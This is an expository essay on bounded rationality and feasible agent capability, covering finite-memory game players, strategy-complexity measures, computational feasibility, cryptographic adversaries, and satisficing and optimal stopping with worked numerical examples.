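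Against tit for tat, the best plan is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which scores 301 points. But the opponent cooperates in every round, so each round looks the same as the one before. The player can recognise round 100 only by counting, which takes 100 states, or seven bits. A player with fewer states must be in the same state in two of the 100 rounds. From then on it repeats the same sequence of states, so if it defects in round 100, it must also have defected earlier.

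Defecting earlier doesn't help, because tit for tat retaliates. Defecting in the last two rounds, for example, gives 299 points, one fewer than cooperating throughout. If both players have at least two but fewer than 100 states, neither can gain by switching from tit for tat while the other keeps to it, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

Abraham Neyman's theorem of 1985, which Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1994, goes much further. As Russell and Subramanian summarise it, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player's number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. A player would need roughly an exponential number of states to remember everything its opponent had done. For 100 rounds, a complete record takes 100 bits, whereas counting the rounds takes only seven.

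Many players covered by the theorem therefore have enough states to count to the last round. Cooperation can survive if they have to use those states for something else. For example, each player might have to follow a long, irregular sequence of moves and punish the other for departing from it. Both lose some points by following the sequence, so the cooperation is only nearly complete.

In this game, less storage can leave both players better off. They can score 300 points with 99 states each, but score only 100 with unlimited storage. The limit matters only if the player has to count the rounds itself. If a scoreboard shows the round number, even a player with very few states can defect in round 100.

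### Universal computers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that universal computers differ only in speed and memory. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and storage. It can imitate any other computer by working out, step by step, what that computer would do. A laptop can imitate a supercomputer, and Maisy, with a pencil and enough paper, can imitate the laptop.

This shows that if one universal computer can complete a computation, every other one could too with enough time and storage. So a supercomputer can't solve a problem by performing a kind of computation that a laptop could never perform.

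Speed and memory determine whether a program is feasible. A mail sorter that jams may be running the same program as one that works, but on a slower machine. Real computers also have a fixed amount of storage, so strictly speaking none of them is universal. To imitate another machine, a computer needs room for a description of that machine, the contents of its memory, and the program that does the imitating. An eight-megabyte computer can't imitate a sixteen-megabyte one whose memory is full of unrelated safe combinations.

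Deutsch's claim also doesn't establish that an agent has the right program or the right facts, so it supports at most a potential capability. Maisy, for example, can imitate any computer in the world and still not know the combination of her safe.

Extra storage also helps some agents more than others. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that people could understand sentences of any length if not for limits such as memory and boredom. Block grants that people probably have an unlimited capacity in this idealised sense, and that his table doesn't. A program that applies rules of grammar can immediately use extra storage to process longer sentences, whereas a table needs somebody to fill in the new entries first. But Block warns that memory and language understanding may be so closely connected in people that it makes no sense to imagine adding memory without changing how they understand language.

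### Notebooks and disks

An agent with very little memory of its own can still keep a great deal of information if its environment stores it. The forgetful agent at the lock with seven known digits had to guess at random because it lacked the ten bits of memory needed to remember its last guess. If the lock goes on showing the last number dialled, the lock stores those ten bits. The agent can then read the number and dial the next one up, and is certain to succeed within two hours.

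A notebook or a disk can count as part of the agent's machine, or as part of the world that the agent observes and changes. On the second view, writing a note is an action and reading it is an observation. The agent can achieve the same things on either view, provided that the time spent writing and reading is counted. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended the first view in *The Extended Mind* (1998) for the case of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. They argued that his notebook does for him what memory does for other people, partly because he always has it with him and trusts what is written in it.

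External storage is usually slower. The server that holds Lichess' partial eight-piece tables has 128 gibibytes of fast memory, and the tables are about 500 times larger than that. The server therefore keeps an index in fast memory and reads the results from disk. That is fast enough for a person studying a position, but a chess program that examines millions of positions a second can't wait for a disk read each time.

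A blank notebook gives Maisy only storage, but one with the combination written in it gives her the fact she lacks.

A claim about an agent's actual capability should count external storage only if the agent will have it when it acts. A chess player at home with a phone can play any seven-piece ending perfectly by looking up each move. In a tournament the rules forbid this, so she can rely only on what she remembers and what she can work out at the board.

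## Where should the line between feasible and infeasible be drawn?

A chess computer with eight megabytes of storage and three minutes for each move has definite limits, so a given program either fits within them or doesn't. A traveller at a ticket machine has limits too, but there is no specification of how complicated a set of instructions she can follow, so somebody has to choose where to draw the line. One option is to set a maximum size for strategies that count as feasible. Another is to limit how fast the work may grow as the problem gets bigger.

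### Counting symbols

In *Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2019) count only strategies simple enough for people to use. They write a strategy as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. The last condition is always true, so the agent always has an action to take.

The complexity of a strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions. Each basic statement counts as one symbol, and so does each "not", "and", "or" and "always". Parentheses and actions don't count. An agent has natural ability at level k if it has a strategy of complexity k or less that achieves its goal whatever the other agents do.

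Here is one of their strategies for buying a ticket:

1. If there is no ticket, and no selection, and no payment, and no error, select a ticket.
2. If there is a selection, pay.
3. Always: wait.

The first condition has four basic statements, four "nots" and three "ands", which makes 11 symbols. The other two conditions have one each, so the complexity is 13. A different list produces the same behaviour:

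1. If there is a payment, wait.
2. If there is a ticket, wait.
3. If there is an error, wait.
4. If there is a selection, pay.
5. Always: select a ticket.

This list has a complexity of only 5 because the order of the rules makes the "nots" unnecessary. The customer reaches rule 5 only if none of the first four applies. According to the paper, no shorter strategy works, so the customer can get a ticket if k is 5 but not if k is 4.

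It makes sense to look for the shortest version. Jamroga and colleagues cite psychological research in which people's difficulty with a concept was often proportional to the length of the shortest formula for it. This gives some support for counting symbols, but it doesn't establish which k to use.

### What the count depends on

The number of symbols in a strategy depends a good deal on how one describes the task. Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone (2020), in *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols*, studied vVote, an electronic system that the Australian state of Victoria used in its 2014 election. A voter can cast her vote and later compare her receipt with a public website. Her strategy has 15 symbols if the comparison is treated as a single action, 17 if it is split into checking the serial number and then the preferences, and 29 if it is described character by character. The voter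 may be doing exactly the same thing in each case, but with k set at 20, only the first two strategies are simple enough.

They also give a strategy for a criminal who infects a voting machine and replaces somebody's vote. It has only 6 symbols, because "infect the machine" is a single action and the measure doesn't count actions, so hacking the election is rated as simpler than voting in it.

The line also depends on the notation used to write strategies. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, extended natural ability to settings in which actions may fail by chance. They point out that a strategy can be exponentially larger when written as a finite automaton than as a list of rules.

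A short strategy can still take a long time to carry out. If the serial number has n characters and there are m candidates, the 29-symbol strategy takes 9 + (2n + 1) + (2m + 1) steps, so a longer serial number adds steps without making the strategy longer. With 12 characters and 10 candidates, it takes 55 steps.

Limiting the size of a strategy doesn't deal with missing information either. A robber who doesn't know the code to a bank vault is in Maisy's position, and no list of rules, however long, is certain to open it.

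*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, December 2025) adds a second limit. Each action uses up part of a budget that agents can't refill. In one example, two allied drones share five units of energy, and each move uses one unit per drone. If both move right twice and then up once, they need six units, which is too many. If both move right once and up once, and then one moves alone while the other hovers, they use exactly five. The paper also allows an agent to achieve a goal partly, on a scale from 0 to 1.

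The paper gives the example's strategy a complexity of 2, the number of rules, but its own definition counts symbols, and the two conditions contain four. Neither rule makes a drone hover, so the plan that uses fewer resources seems to need a third rule.

The energy budget is still less arbitrary than k, because a battery holds a definite charge. The same is true of the chess computer's eight megabytes. A fixed number is a good limit when the agent's equipment sets it. k is arbitrary because nothing about the traveller makes a strategy of ten symbols feasible and one of eleven infeasible.

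### Counting growth

Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, make this objection to fixed limits and propose growth rates instead. They consider a family of games of increasing size and ask how the number of computing steps grows with the size. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, eventually overtakes any polynomial. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and EXPTIME is the corresponding class for exponential time.

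An agent has *uniform ability* within a class if there is a single program that meets three conditions:

- It takes a description of any game in the family, together with what the agent has observed so far, and returns the agent's next action.
- It achieves the goal in every game in the family, whatever the other agents do.
- The number of steps it needs for a decision grows no faster than the class allows.

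Their main example is a coffee machine that makes n cups at once. Alice makes the first half of n choices and Bob makes the rest. Each choice is to request sugar or to skip. The machine counts the requests and finds the Fibonacci number in that position. (The Fibonacci numbers are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it.) It writes this number in binary, with one digit for each cup, and puts sugar in the cups whose digit is 1. Bob gets the last cup, so his coffee is sweet exactly when the Fibonacci number is odd.

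Bob can always get sugar, because consecutive Fibonacci numbers are never both even. He skips every choice until his last one, then checks whether the Fibonacci number for the current count is odd. If it is, he skips again. If it is even, he requests sugar, which moves the count to one whose Fibonacci number is odd.

The difficulty depends on how Bob does the check. Suppose there are 200 cups and Alice has made 100 requests, so Bob needs to know whether the 100th Fibonacci number is odd.

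| Bob's method | Work for the 100th number |
|---|---|
| Work out the two previous numbers from scratch, and do the same for each of those | about 10^21 calculations |
| Start from 1 and 1 and keep adding | about 100 additions |
| See whether 100 is divisible by three | one division |

The first method takes exponential time and would take about 36,000 years at a billion calculations a second. The second takes polynomial time, so Dima and Jamroga conclude that Bob has polynomial-time ability. The third, which isn't in the paper, works because every third Fibonacci number is even and the rest are odd, so Bob doesn't need to calculate any of them.

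On their definition, Bob has this ability even if the slow method is the only one he knows. They require only that a fast program exists, not that he could find it or check that it works. If he does know only the slow method, getting sweet coffee is a potential capability for him in the narrower sense.

### One program or many

Their main results use a harder game, based on a standard problem in logic, which can be pictured as a cook deciding which dishes to serve. Each guest has a few wishes, such as "soup" or "no fish", and is happy if the menu meets at least one of them. An opponent secretly picks a guest, and the cook wins if that guest is happy, so the only sure way to win is to find a menu that makes every guest happy. For example, if Ann wants soup or no fish, and Ben wants bread or no soup, a menu of soup and bread makes both happy.

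The family contains every game of this kind in which a suitable menu exists. The cook can always find one by trying every menu, so she has exponential-time ability. With 100 dishes, though, there are about 10^30 menus.

Suppose one program could find a suitable menu in polynomial time whenever one existed. People could then use it to find out, for any set of guests, whether some menu would make them all happy. They would run the program on the guests' wishes and check its menu. If that menu left somebody unhappy, no menu would work.

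This is the satisfiability problem. It belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as it can check a menu. It is also "NP-complete", which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. P and NP would then be the same class. Most researchers think they are different, but nobody has proved it.

Dima and Jamroga therefore conclude that polynomial-time ability is strictly weaker than exponential-time ability. They state this without qualification in their abstract, but their proof works only if P ≠ NP.

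In the same game, the cook's ability depends on whether she must use one program for the whole family of games. If she may use a separate program for each game, she has *adaptive* polynomial-time ability, because for any particular set of guests some very short program outputs a menu that works. If P ≠ NP, she still has no single fast program that wins every game.

Adaptive ability was introduced with security in mind. When a bank switches to longer keys, an intruder may take time to prepare a new attack for the new length. That is a reasonable worry, but the definition counts only the time the attack takes to run, so the intruder would count as able even if the preparation took longer than the universe has existed.

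Natural strategies have a similar problem. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano's *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability* (2017) proves that deciding whether an agent has a strategy of at most k symbols is NP-complete if k can vary. A strategy can therefore be short enough to remember but still hard to find.

### No general test

Dima and Jamroga prove that no method can take a family of games and determine whether an agent has uniform ability. Their proof uses an agent that can only wait.

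We can build a family of games from any computer program. In game k, the agent watches the program's first k steps, and its goal is that the program doesn't halt during those steps. Waiting takes almost no computation, and it achieves the goal in every game if and only if the program runs forever. A method for checking whether an agent can achieve its goal in every game would therefore also determine whether any given program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this.

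The agent's decisions are trivial here, and all the difficulty comes from the infinite family of games. But the problem is also undecidable for some single games in which two agents with different observations cooperate against a third. People can still settle particular cases, such as Bob's coffee.

### One game of a fixed size

Growth rates do little to separate feasible from infeasible strategies in a single finite game. Dima and Jamroga prove that if one agent has any winning strategy in such a game, it has one that runs in linear time. This is because a program can store the right action for every situation, and the definition treats the size of the game, and therefore the size of the program, as a constant.

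Chess on the usual board is a single finite game. If White has a winning strategy, it counts as fast when speed is judged by how running time grows with the size of the problem, even though a table of the strategy might be far too big to store. To study that growth in chess, one has to consider larger and larger boards. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an n-by-n board requires exponential time, but their theorem doesn't establish how long a player would need on an eight-by-eight board.

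Even in a family of games, growth rates can mislead people about the sizes that matter to them. A method that takes n^10 steps is polynomial, but for a problem of size 100 it needs 10^20 steps, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. A method that takes 1.01^n steps is exponential, but it needs only about three steps for the same problem and remains faster until the size reaches about 9,000.

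For one machine with one deadline, it makes sense to count the steps and compare them with the time available. Growth rates are more useful when the size of the problem will change, because they show whether a computer twice as fast could solve much larger problems or only slightly larger ones.

### Infeasible as far as anyone knows

Proving that something is feasible takes only one program that does it, but proving that it is infeasible requires ruling out every program, including those nobody has thought of. For example, someone who knew only Bob's first method might have concluded that nobody could be sure of getting sweet coffee from a 200-cup machine.

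We can prove infeasibility in some cases, such as the ten-digit lock with a one-hour limit and the robot with too little memory to store a thousand combinations. The proofs work by counting what the agent has to try or store, so they hold however clever the program is.

Proofs of infeasibility are much rarer when the agent, like Boris, has all the information and lacks only computation. The theorem about large chessboards is an exception. Usually the claim that something is infeasible depends on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP, or just on the fact that many people have looked for a fast method without finding one. Such evidence can be strong, but a new algorithm could overturn the claim.

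If nobody knows whether a fast program exists for a task, it is also unknown whether the result is a potential capability in the narrower sense or only in the wider one.

### Adversaries

In cryptography, people have to decide how much an adversary could work out, and the answer depends on the cipher.

The one-time pad is safe even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The sender and receiver share a random key that is as long as the message, and they use it only once. To encrypt, the sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the corresponding letter of the message, starting again from A after Z. Suppose an adversary intercepts KQZB. If the key was SXZD, the message is STAY. If the key was YCEX, the message is MOVE. The adversary can try all 456,976 possible keys, but she will get every four-letter string exactly once and have no way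 to tell which one was sent.

Stinson's *Cryptography* (1995) gives Claude Shannon's general result. Suppose a cipher has equal numbers of possible messages, keys and encrypted messages. Then it has perfect secrecy if and only if every key is equally likely and exactly one key turns any given message into any given encrypted message.

The protection disappears if the sender uses the same key twice. The adversary can then guess part of one message, work out the key it implies, and see whether that key turns the other message into sensible text.

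Shannon also proved that every theoretically unbreakable cipher has the same requirements as the one-time pad, according to History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte in perfect secrecy must first share a gigabyte of random key, which is rarely practical.

Most ciphers use a short key for long messages. A key of 128 bits has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. An adversary who intercepted a long message and had unlimited computing power could try them all and recognise the right one, because the others would produce gibberish. At a trillion keys a second, this would take about 10^19 years. Reading the message is therefore possible in principle, but trying every key is not a feasible way to do it.

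Stinson considers calling a cipher computationally secure if the *best* algorithm for breaking it needs at least N operations, for some fixed number N. This limit is again fixed, but N can be so large that its exact value hardly matters. The harder problem is that the best algorithm may be one that nobody has discovered, so in practice people have to go by the best one they know.

The RSA cipher shows how much that can change. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large public number, much like the number on the plate of Maisy's safe. Nobody has proved that this is hard, and it might turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP. In 1977, *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, with an estimate that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years using the best algorithm then known. In 1994, about 600 volunteers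 factored the 129-digit number in eight months. They had faster computers, but also a much better algorithm that mathematicians had developed since 1977.

The message was always readable in principle, but in 1977 nobody had the actual capability to read it. Anyone who wanted to keep it secret until 1994 still had to consider potential capability, because an adversary can store a message and wait for a better method. The same applies to anyone now encrypting medical records that must stay private for fifty years. Dima and Jamroga note that quantum computers may also shift the line between feasible and infeasible attacks.

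A designer should be cautious about assuming that travellers can work out how to use a ticket machine, since overestimating them produces a machine they can't use, whereas underestimating attackers produces a system they can break. Jamroga and colleagues choose their examples of k accordingly, suggesting that a customer should be able to buy a ticket with a strategy of at most 10 symbols, but that a voting system might need to rule out every vote-selling strategy of up to 50.

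## What should an agent aim for when the best solution is out of reach?

A woman is selling her house. Buyers make offers one at a time, and she has to accept or refuse each one before she hears the next. The best price is reachable, since she only has to say yes to the right offer. But when that offer comes, she can't know that no later one will be higher.

Simon uses this sale as an example in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, where the seller decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. This rule treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, although any sensible person would prefer $25,000. Simon answers that the seller may never have both offers at once. Even if she did, each extra thousand dollars might matter less to her than the one before, and sorting prices into "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" would then be a fair approximation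 to what she wants.

### Why real choosers don't maximise

To maximise, an agent has to know its options, work out the possible results of each and their probabilities, and rank all the results on a single scale. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. Often they can't. For example, someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of work may not know how many degrees of warmth are worth a thousand dollars. She can still set a minimum for each and take a job that meets all three.

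The amount of computation is another obstacle. From a position in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player can be played in about 10^24 ways. In two such positions, Simon looked for a move that might lead to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and went on to another move if a reply spoiled the plan. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. A player who finds a forced checkmate this way has no reason to look for another one.

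How much satisficing saves depends on how many of the won positions a player can recognise as won. It also depends on the standard for a good enough move. If only one move in a position wins, looking for a winning move is the same task as looking for the best one.

### Aspirations that rise and fall

An agent may search for ever if its standard is too high, and will accept the first option it finds if its standard is too low. Simon suggested, as a "vague principle", that this standard, or aspiration level, rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it doesn't. Lowering the standard ensures that some option will eventually qualify, while raising it reduces the number that do.

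An agent can also respond to failure by widening its search. A couple who can't find a house with a garden that they can afford could settle for a balcony or start looking in the next town. Simon calls an agent more persistent the more it relies on widening the search. Looking in the next town might give the couple a new ability, but settling for a balcony doesn't, because they could have had one all along.

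In an appendix, Simon works out what a fully informed seller would do. Each day, she should set her acceptance price equal to what she can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day and sets all her later prices optimally. She can find these prices by working backwards from a final day, when she will accept any offer, but she needs to know how likely each offer is on every remaining day. A seller without that knowledge can start high, watch the offers and adjust her price until somebody meets it. Simon thought people could manage this kind of adjustment.

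### Five looks or three

Suppose that offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each look at an offer costs 0.02. An agent with standard *s* accepts a given offer with probability 1 − *s*, so it needs 1/(1 − *s*) looks on average. The offer it accepts averages (1 + *s*)/2. After costs, it is left with an average of

(1 + *s*)/2 − 0.02/(1 − *s*).

The best standard is the one at which another look would only just be worth its cost. If the agent has an offer of exactly *s*, the next one is better with probability 1 − *s*, and then better by (1 − *s*)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − *s*)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives

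*s* = 1 − √(2 × 0.02) = 0.8.

An agent with this standard takes five looks on average.

| Standard | Average number of looks | Average result after costs | Chance of meeting it within three looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 87.5% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 66% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.75 | 27% |

Now suppose the agent has time for only three looks and can't go back to an offer it has refused. The chance that at least one offer is 0.8 or better is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. No program can raise that chance, because the offers don't depend on the program. If ending with nothing counts as zero, an agent that insists on at least 0.8 averages 0.39 after costs, while one that insists on at least 0.5 averages 0.62.

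"Getting 0.8 or better" is therefore not an actual capability of this agent, but "getting 0.5 or better" is, if 87.5% counts as reliable. The highest level that an agent can reach with probability *r* in *n* looks is (1 − *r*)^(1/*n*). An agent that has to be 99% sure of success can aim for only about 0.22 with three looks, but for about 0.63 with ten. To match an aspiration level to an actual capability, one can decide how reliable success has to be and then find the highest level the agent can reach that reliably.

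An agent that only wants the best average can beat any fixed standard by using Simon's backward calculation. On the last look it should take anything, which is worth 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 on average. On the second look it should therefore accept anything above 0.48, and on the first, by the same reasoning, anything above about 0.60. This rule averages 0.66.

The answer changes if the agent can go back to offers it has refused. It should then still stop at 0.8, even with only three looks, because looking further never loses an offer. When it stops looking, it takes the best offer it has seen. That offer is 0.8 or better only 49% of the time, so the agent can't count on meeting its stopping standard.

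### Is satisficing just optimising with the costs included?

The standard of 0.8 is both an aspiration level and the solution to an optimisation problem. The economist Roy Radner points out in *Satisficing* that the same holds for anyone who searches at a constant cost per look and knows how the offers are distributed. One could conclude that satisficing is nothing new, and that Simon's seller is an ordinary maximiser who takes the value of her time into account.

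Simon wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that if an agent could measure its results and its search costs in the same units, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. His central argument was that agents generally don't know these costs. The woman selling her house also doesn't know what the next ten buyers will offer, so she can't calculate the best standard for accepting an offer.

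In other problems, the best policy isn't an aspiration level. Radner mentions such cases, and Michael Rothschild studied searchers who don't know the distribution of prices. Suppose a seller knows she is in one of two kinds of town. In one, every buyer offers 0.3. In the other, nearly all buyers offer 0.9 and a few offer 0.5. If her first offer is 0.3, she should take it, because she now knows she will never get more. If it is 0.5, she should refuse it and wait for 0.9. No aspiration level gives this policy, because any minimum low enough to accept 0.3 would also accept 0.5.

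There is also some disagreement about what to evaluate. Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, separates whether a choice suits the agent's goals from whether the agent reached it by sensible deliberation. A seller who accepts $16,000 the day before somebody would have offered $25,000 has made a poor sale but may have used a good method.

If people are really optimising, their standards should change when the cost of looking changes, and shouldn't change when nothing relevant has.

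### What people do when they search

Choices alone can't test whether a person takes the first satisfactory option she finds, because whatever she picks could have been that option if she searched in a suitable order. An experimenter also has to observe some of the search.

In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin had New York University students choose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was written out in words as an addition and subtraction problem with three or seven operations, so finding its value took some work. In the plain version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices and missed the best option almost 38% of the time. The rate was 7% with ten three-operation problems and 65% with forty seven-operation problems.

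In another version, with 76 students, the computer picked a random moment within two minutes and paid whatever the student had selected at that moment. This gave students a reason to keep the best option found so far selected, so their clicks partially recorded the search. Students nearly always switched to something better, and for 68 of them this pattern was much stronger than random clicking would produce. Caplin and colleagues then estimated one stopping standard for each type of list. Students kept searching when their best option so far was below the standard and stopped when it was above in about 86% of decisions with simple sums and 78% with complicated ones, against 50% by chance. The standards were estimated from the same decisions, so the fit looks a little better than it would on new ones. A rule of stopping after a fixed time fit their choices much less well.

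So these students satisficed, but it is less clear that they did so optimally. Their standards were lower for complicated sums, as expected if those take more effort to read. But their standards also rose with the length of the list, which makes no difference in the theory of optimal search. In the plain version with simple sums, the estimated standard was $10.05 for ten options and $16.38 for forty. For a student who values every dollar equally, $10.05 is optimal if the effort of reading one sum is equivalent to losing about 32 cents, and $16.38 is optimal if it is equivalent to losing about 6 cents, but the sums were equally hard to read in both lists.

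In the version with the random moment, further searching becomes less and less likely to affect the payment as the two minutes pass, so an optimiser would gradually lower her standard. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that students did this. In four of the six types of list, students' standards were somewhat lower overall than in the plain version, as an optimiser's would be. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may use a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, without tuning it carefully to each one.

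Other studies have found other stopping rules. In *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Mark Dean (2017) lists two predictions of the satisficing model that can be tested when researchers can see exactly what people looked at. People should choose the last thing they looked at, unless they looked at everything, and they should be more likely to stop after seeing something good. Babur De los Santos, Ali Hortaçsu and Matthijs Wildenbeest had tested similar predictions in 2012 on records of people buying books online, and both failed. Shoppers went back to shops they had already visited, and the prices they had seen didn't affect whether they kept looking. They behaved more as if they had decided in advance how many shops to visit. That is reasonable when buying a book, since prices vary by only a few dollars and visiting another shop takes a few clicks.

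Under time pressure, people seem to combine features of optimal search and satisficing. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked the eyes of people choosing a snack from a display and found this combination in how they decided when to stop looking. Participants were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, but they looked at some parts of the display more often than others, which biased their choices.

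In a more recent test, as in the three-look example, people couldn't go back to an offer they had refused. With ten offers between 0 and 1 and no cost for looking, the best standard is 0.85 for the first offer, 0.78 for the fifth and 0.50 for the ninth, so it falls slowly at first and then quickly. Christiane Baumann and colleagues found in *A linear threshold model for optimal stopping behavior* (2020) that people's standards are better described by a straight line, which changes by the same amount at every step. A straight line is easier to follow than a curve, and people adjusted its slope to different distributions of offers.

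### Deciding how long to think

Good's type II rationality, which takes the time and effort of thinking into account, is hard to follow as advice. To decide how long to think about a chess move, a player has to estimate how much the move would improve with more thought. Making that estimate also takes thought, so she first has to decide how long to spend on it, and so on without end.

In the search example, with 0.02 deducted for each look, an agent that guesses a standard of 0.75 averages 0.795, and one that works out the best standard averages 0.8. If the calculation carries the same deduction as one look, guessing is better. But the agent can't know that the improvement is only 0.005 until it has done the calculation. Radner thinks that one eventually reaches a level at which it is no longer useful to assume that the agent is searching optimally.

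Bounded optimality, which asks for the program that scores best on the agent's machine, stops the regress by not asking the agent to choose. If a program spends time deciding how long to think, that time counts against its score in the same way as any other computing. The agent doesn't have to prove that its program is the best one, or even consider the question. It only has to run it. (Whoever writes the program still has to find it.)

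Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to people in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). A researcher first describes the problem people have to solve, then makes assumptions about which mental operations the brain can perform and how much time and effort each one takes. The resource-rational strategy is the one built from these operations that has the highest expected value after a deduction for the time and effort it is expected to take. The researcher compares this strategy with what people do, and revises the assumptions if they don't match. Evolution and learning could have led people to strategies that come close to the resource-rational one, so Lieder and Griffiths don't suppose that people perform this optimisation in their heads.

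Edward Vul and colleagues argued in *One and Done?* (2014) that it is often best to decide after imagining only one or a few possible outcomes. Suppose there are two options, and the probability that the first is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who knew the probability would choose correctly 75% of the time. Someone who imagines a single outcome, drawn according to that probability, and acts on it is right 67% of the time. If she imagines three outcomes and goes with the majority, she is right 70% of the time. If each outcome takes a second to imagine and many such choices are waiting, she can make 60 choices in a minute by imagining one outcome for each, and get about 40 right. If she imagines three for each, she can make only 20 choices and get about 14 right.

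When people depart from the predicted strategy, researchers using this approach can always suppose that some mental operation takes more time or effort than they had thought. Frederick Callaway and colleagues (2022) found that people's planning broadly matched the best strategy once the time and effort of planning were counted, but departed from it systematically. They thought the departures might come from constraints nobody had identified yet. They may be right, but the same explanation could be offered for almost any departure. Dobromir Rahnev objected that researchers had at times gone from using resource rationality as a method for building theories to claiming that people really are resource-rational, which needs its own evidence.

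Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues raised a harder case. If two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier. People expect big things to be heavy, which should make the larger one feel heavier. Saving effort could explain why an estimate is rough, but it doesn't obviously explain why an expectation would push the estimate in the opposite direction.

### Rules that suit their surroundings

Simon's 1955 paper was mainly about the agent making the choice, and its sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), was about the agent's environment. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory.

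In the sequel, Simon imagined an animal that needs only food and wanders through a landscape of branching paths, with food at random points. If *d* paths lead on from each point and the animal can see *v* moves ahead, each move brings about *d*^*v* new points into view. If a fraction *p* of the points have food, the chance that it sees none in *m* moves is

(1 − *p*)^(*m* × *d*^*v*).

Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the animal sees three moves ahead. It sees 1,000 new points with each move. The chance of seeing no food is about 14% after 20 moves and about 1 in 22,000 after 100. An animal that can go a little over 100 moves between meals will hardly ever starve, although it never compares one meal with another. An animal with the same habits would soon die if food were much scarcer.

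Gerd Gigerenzer and others developed this idea into a theory of ecological rationality, which holds that a decision rule is rational to the extent that it suits the environment in which the agent uses it. Researchers assess this by comparing the rule with others on a measure such as profit or accuracy. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, use this approach to explain why researchers disagree about satisficing. When an agent knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in the example with offers between 0 and 1, one can calculate the best policy, and satisficing can at most match it. But often nobody can list everything that might happen, or the problem is too large to solve. The best policy is then unknown, and a simple rule may beat a complicated one.

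For example, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared 14 methods of choosing an investment portfolio with the rule of dividing money equally among all the available investments. None of the 14 was consistently better across seven sets of data. The standard optimising method has to use past returns to estimate how each investment will behave, and errors in these estimates outweigh the benefit of optimising. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with 25 investments, this method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split.

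Some real sellers also behave like Simon's house seller. In *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market* (2016), Artinger and Gigerenzer reported that 97% of the German used-car dealers they studied set a price, kept it for a while, and lowered it if the car didn't sell. Dealers adjusted the starting price and the waiting time to local conditions, such as the number of competitors.

For some goals, a simple rule is provably good enough. Radner describes a manager who supervises several activities but can attend to only one at a time. Each improves on average while she attends to it and declines while she doesn't. She "puts out fires", always working on whichever activity is doing worst. Suppose an activity gains 3 points a week with her attention and loses 1 without it. With three activities, each gets a third of her time and gains a third of a point a week on average. With four, the gains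 and losses cancel out. Radner reports that if any way of dividing her time gives the activities some chance of surviving for ever, putting out fires does too. A cleverer rule might still achieve faster growth or a better chance of survival.

None of this explains how agents come to have rules that suit their surroundings. Patricia Rich and colleagues argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) that resource-rational analysis and Gigerenzer's approach both rely on evolution to produce these rules. But finding a good set of rules can itself be intractable, and evolution has limited time too. So although people plainly have some good rules, one can't assume that their rules are anywhere near the best their brains could run.

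### When no plan is best

Pollock thought that looking for the best plan could be a mistake even for an agent with unlimited time. In a 1983 article, he imagined a wine that keeps improving forever. If its owner is immortal, she has no best time to drink it, because waiting another year would always be better, so she will never drink it if she holds out for the best time.

Pollock's later book *Thinking about Acting* (2006) applies this to ordinary planning. An agent can't compare all its possible plans, and it can't judge a plan in isolation, because the value of going to the bank at eleven depends on what else the agent intends to do that morning. Pollock proposed that an agent keep one master plan for everything it intends to do and look for changes that improve it. The agent can reasonably adopt such a change as long as it hasn't found a better one.

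Pollock's approach is close to satisficing, but Simon's agent stops searching once an option meets its aspiration level, whereas Pollock's agent needs no aspiration level and remains ready to replace its plan. Like an anytime algorithm, it always has something to act on if time runs out. The difference matters most when switching plans is easy. A traveller can change routes if she notices a shorter one on the way, but a seller who has signed the contract for her house can't accept a better offer.

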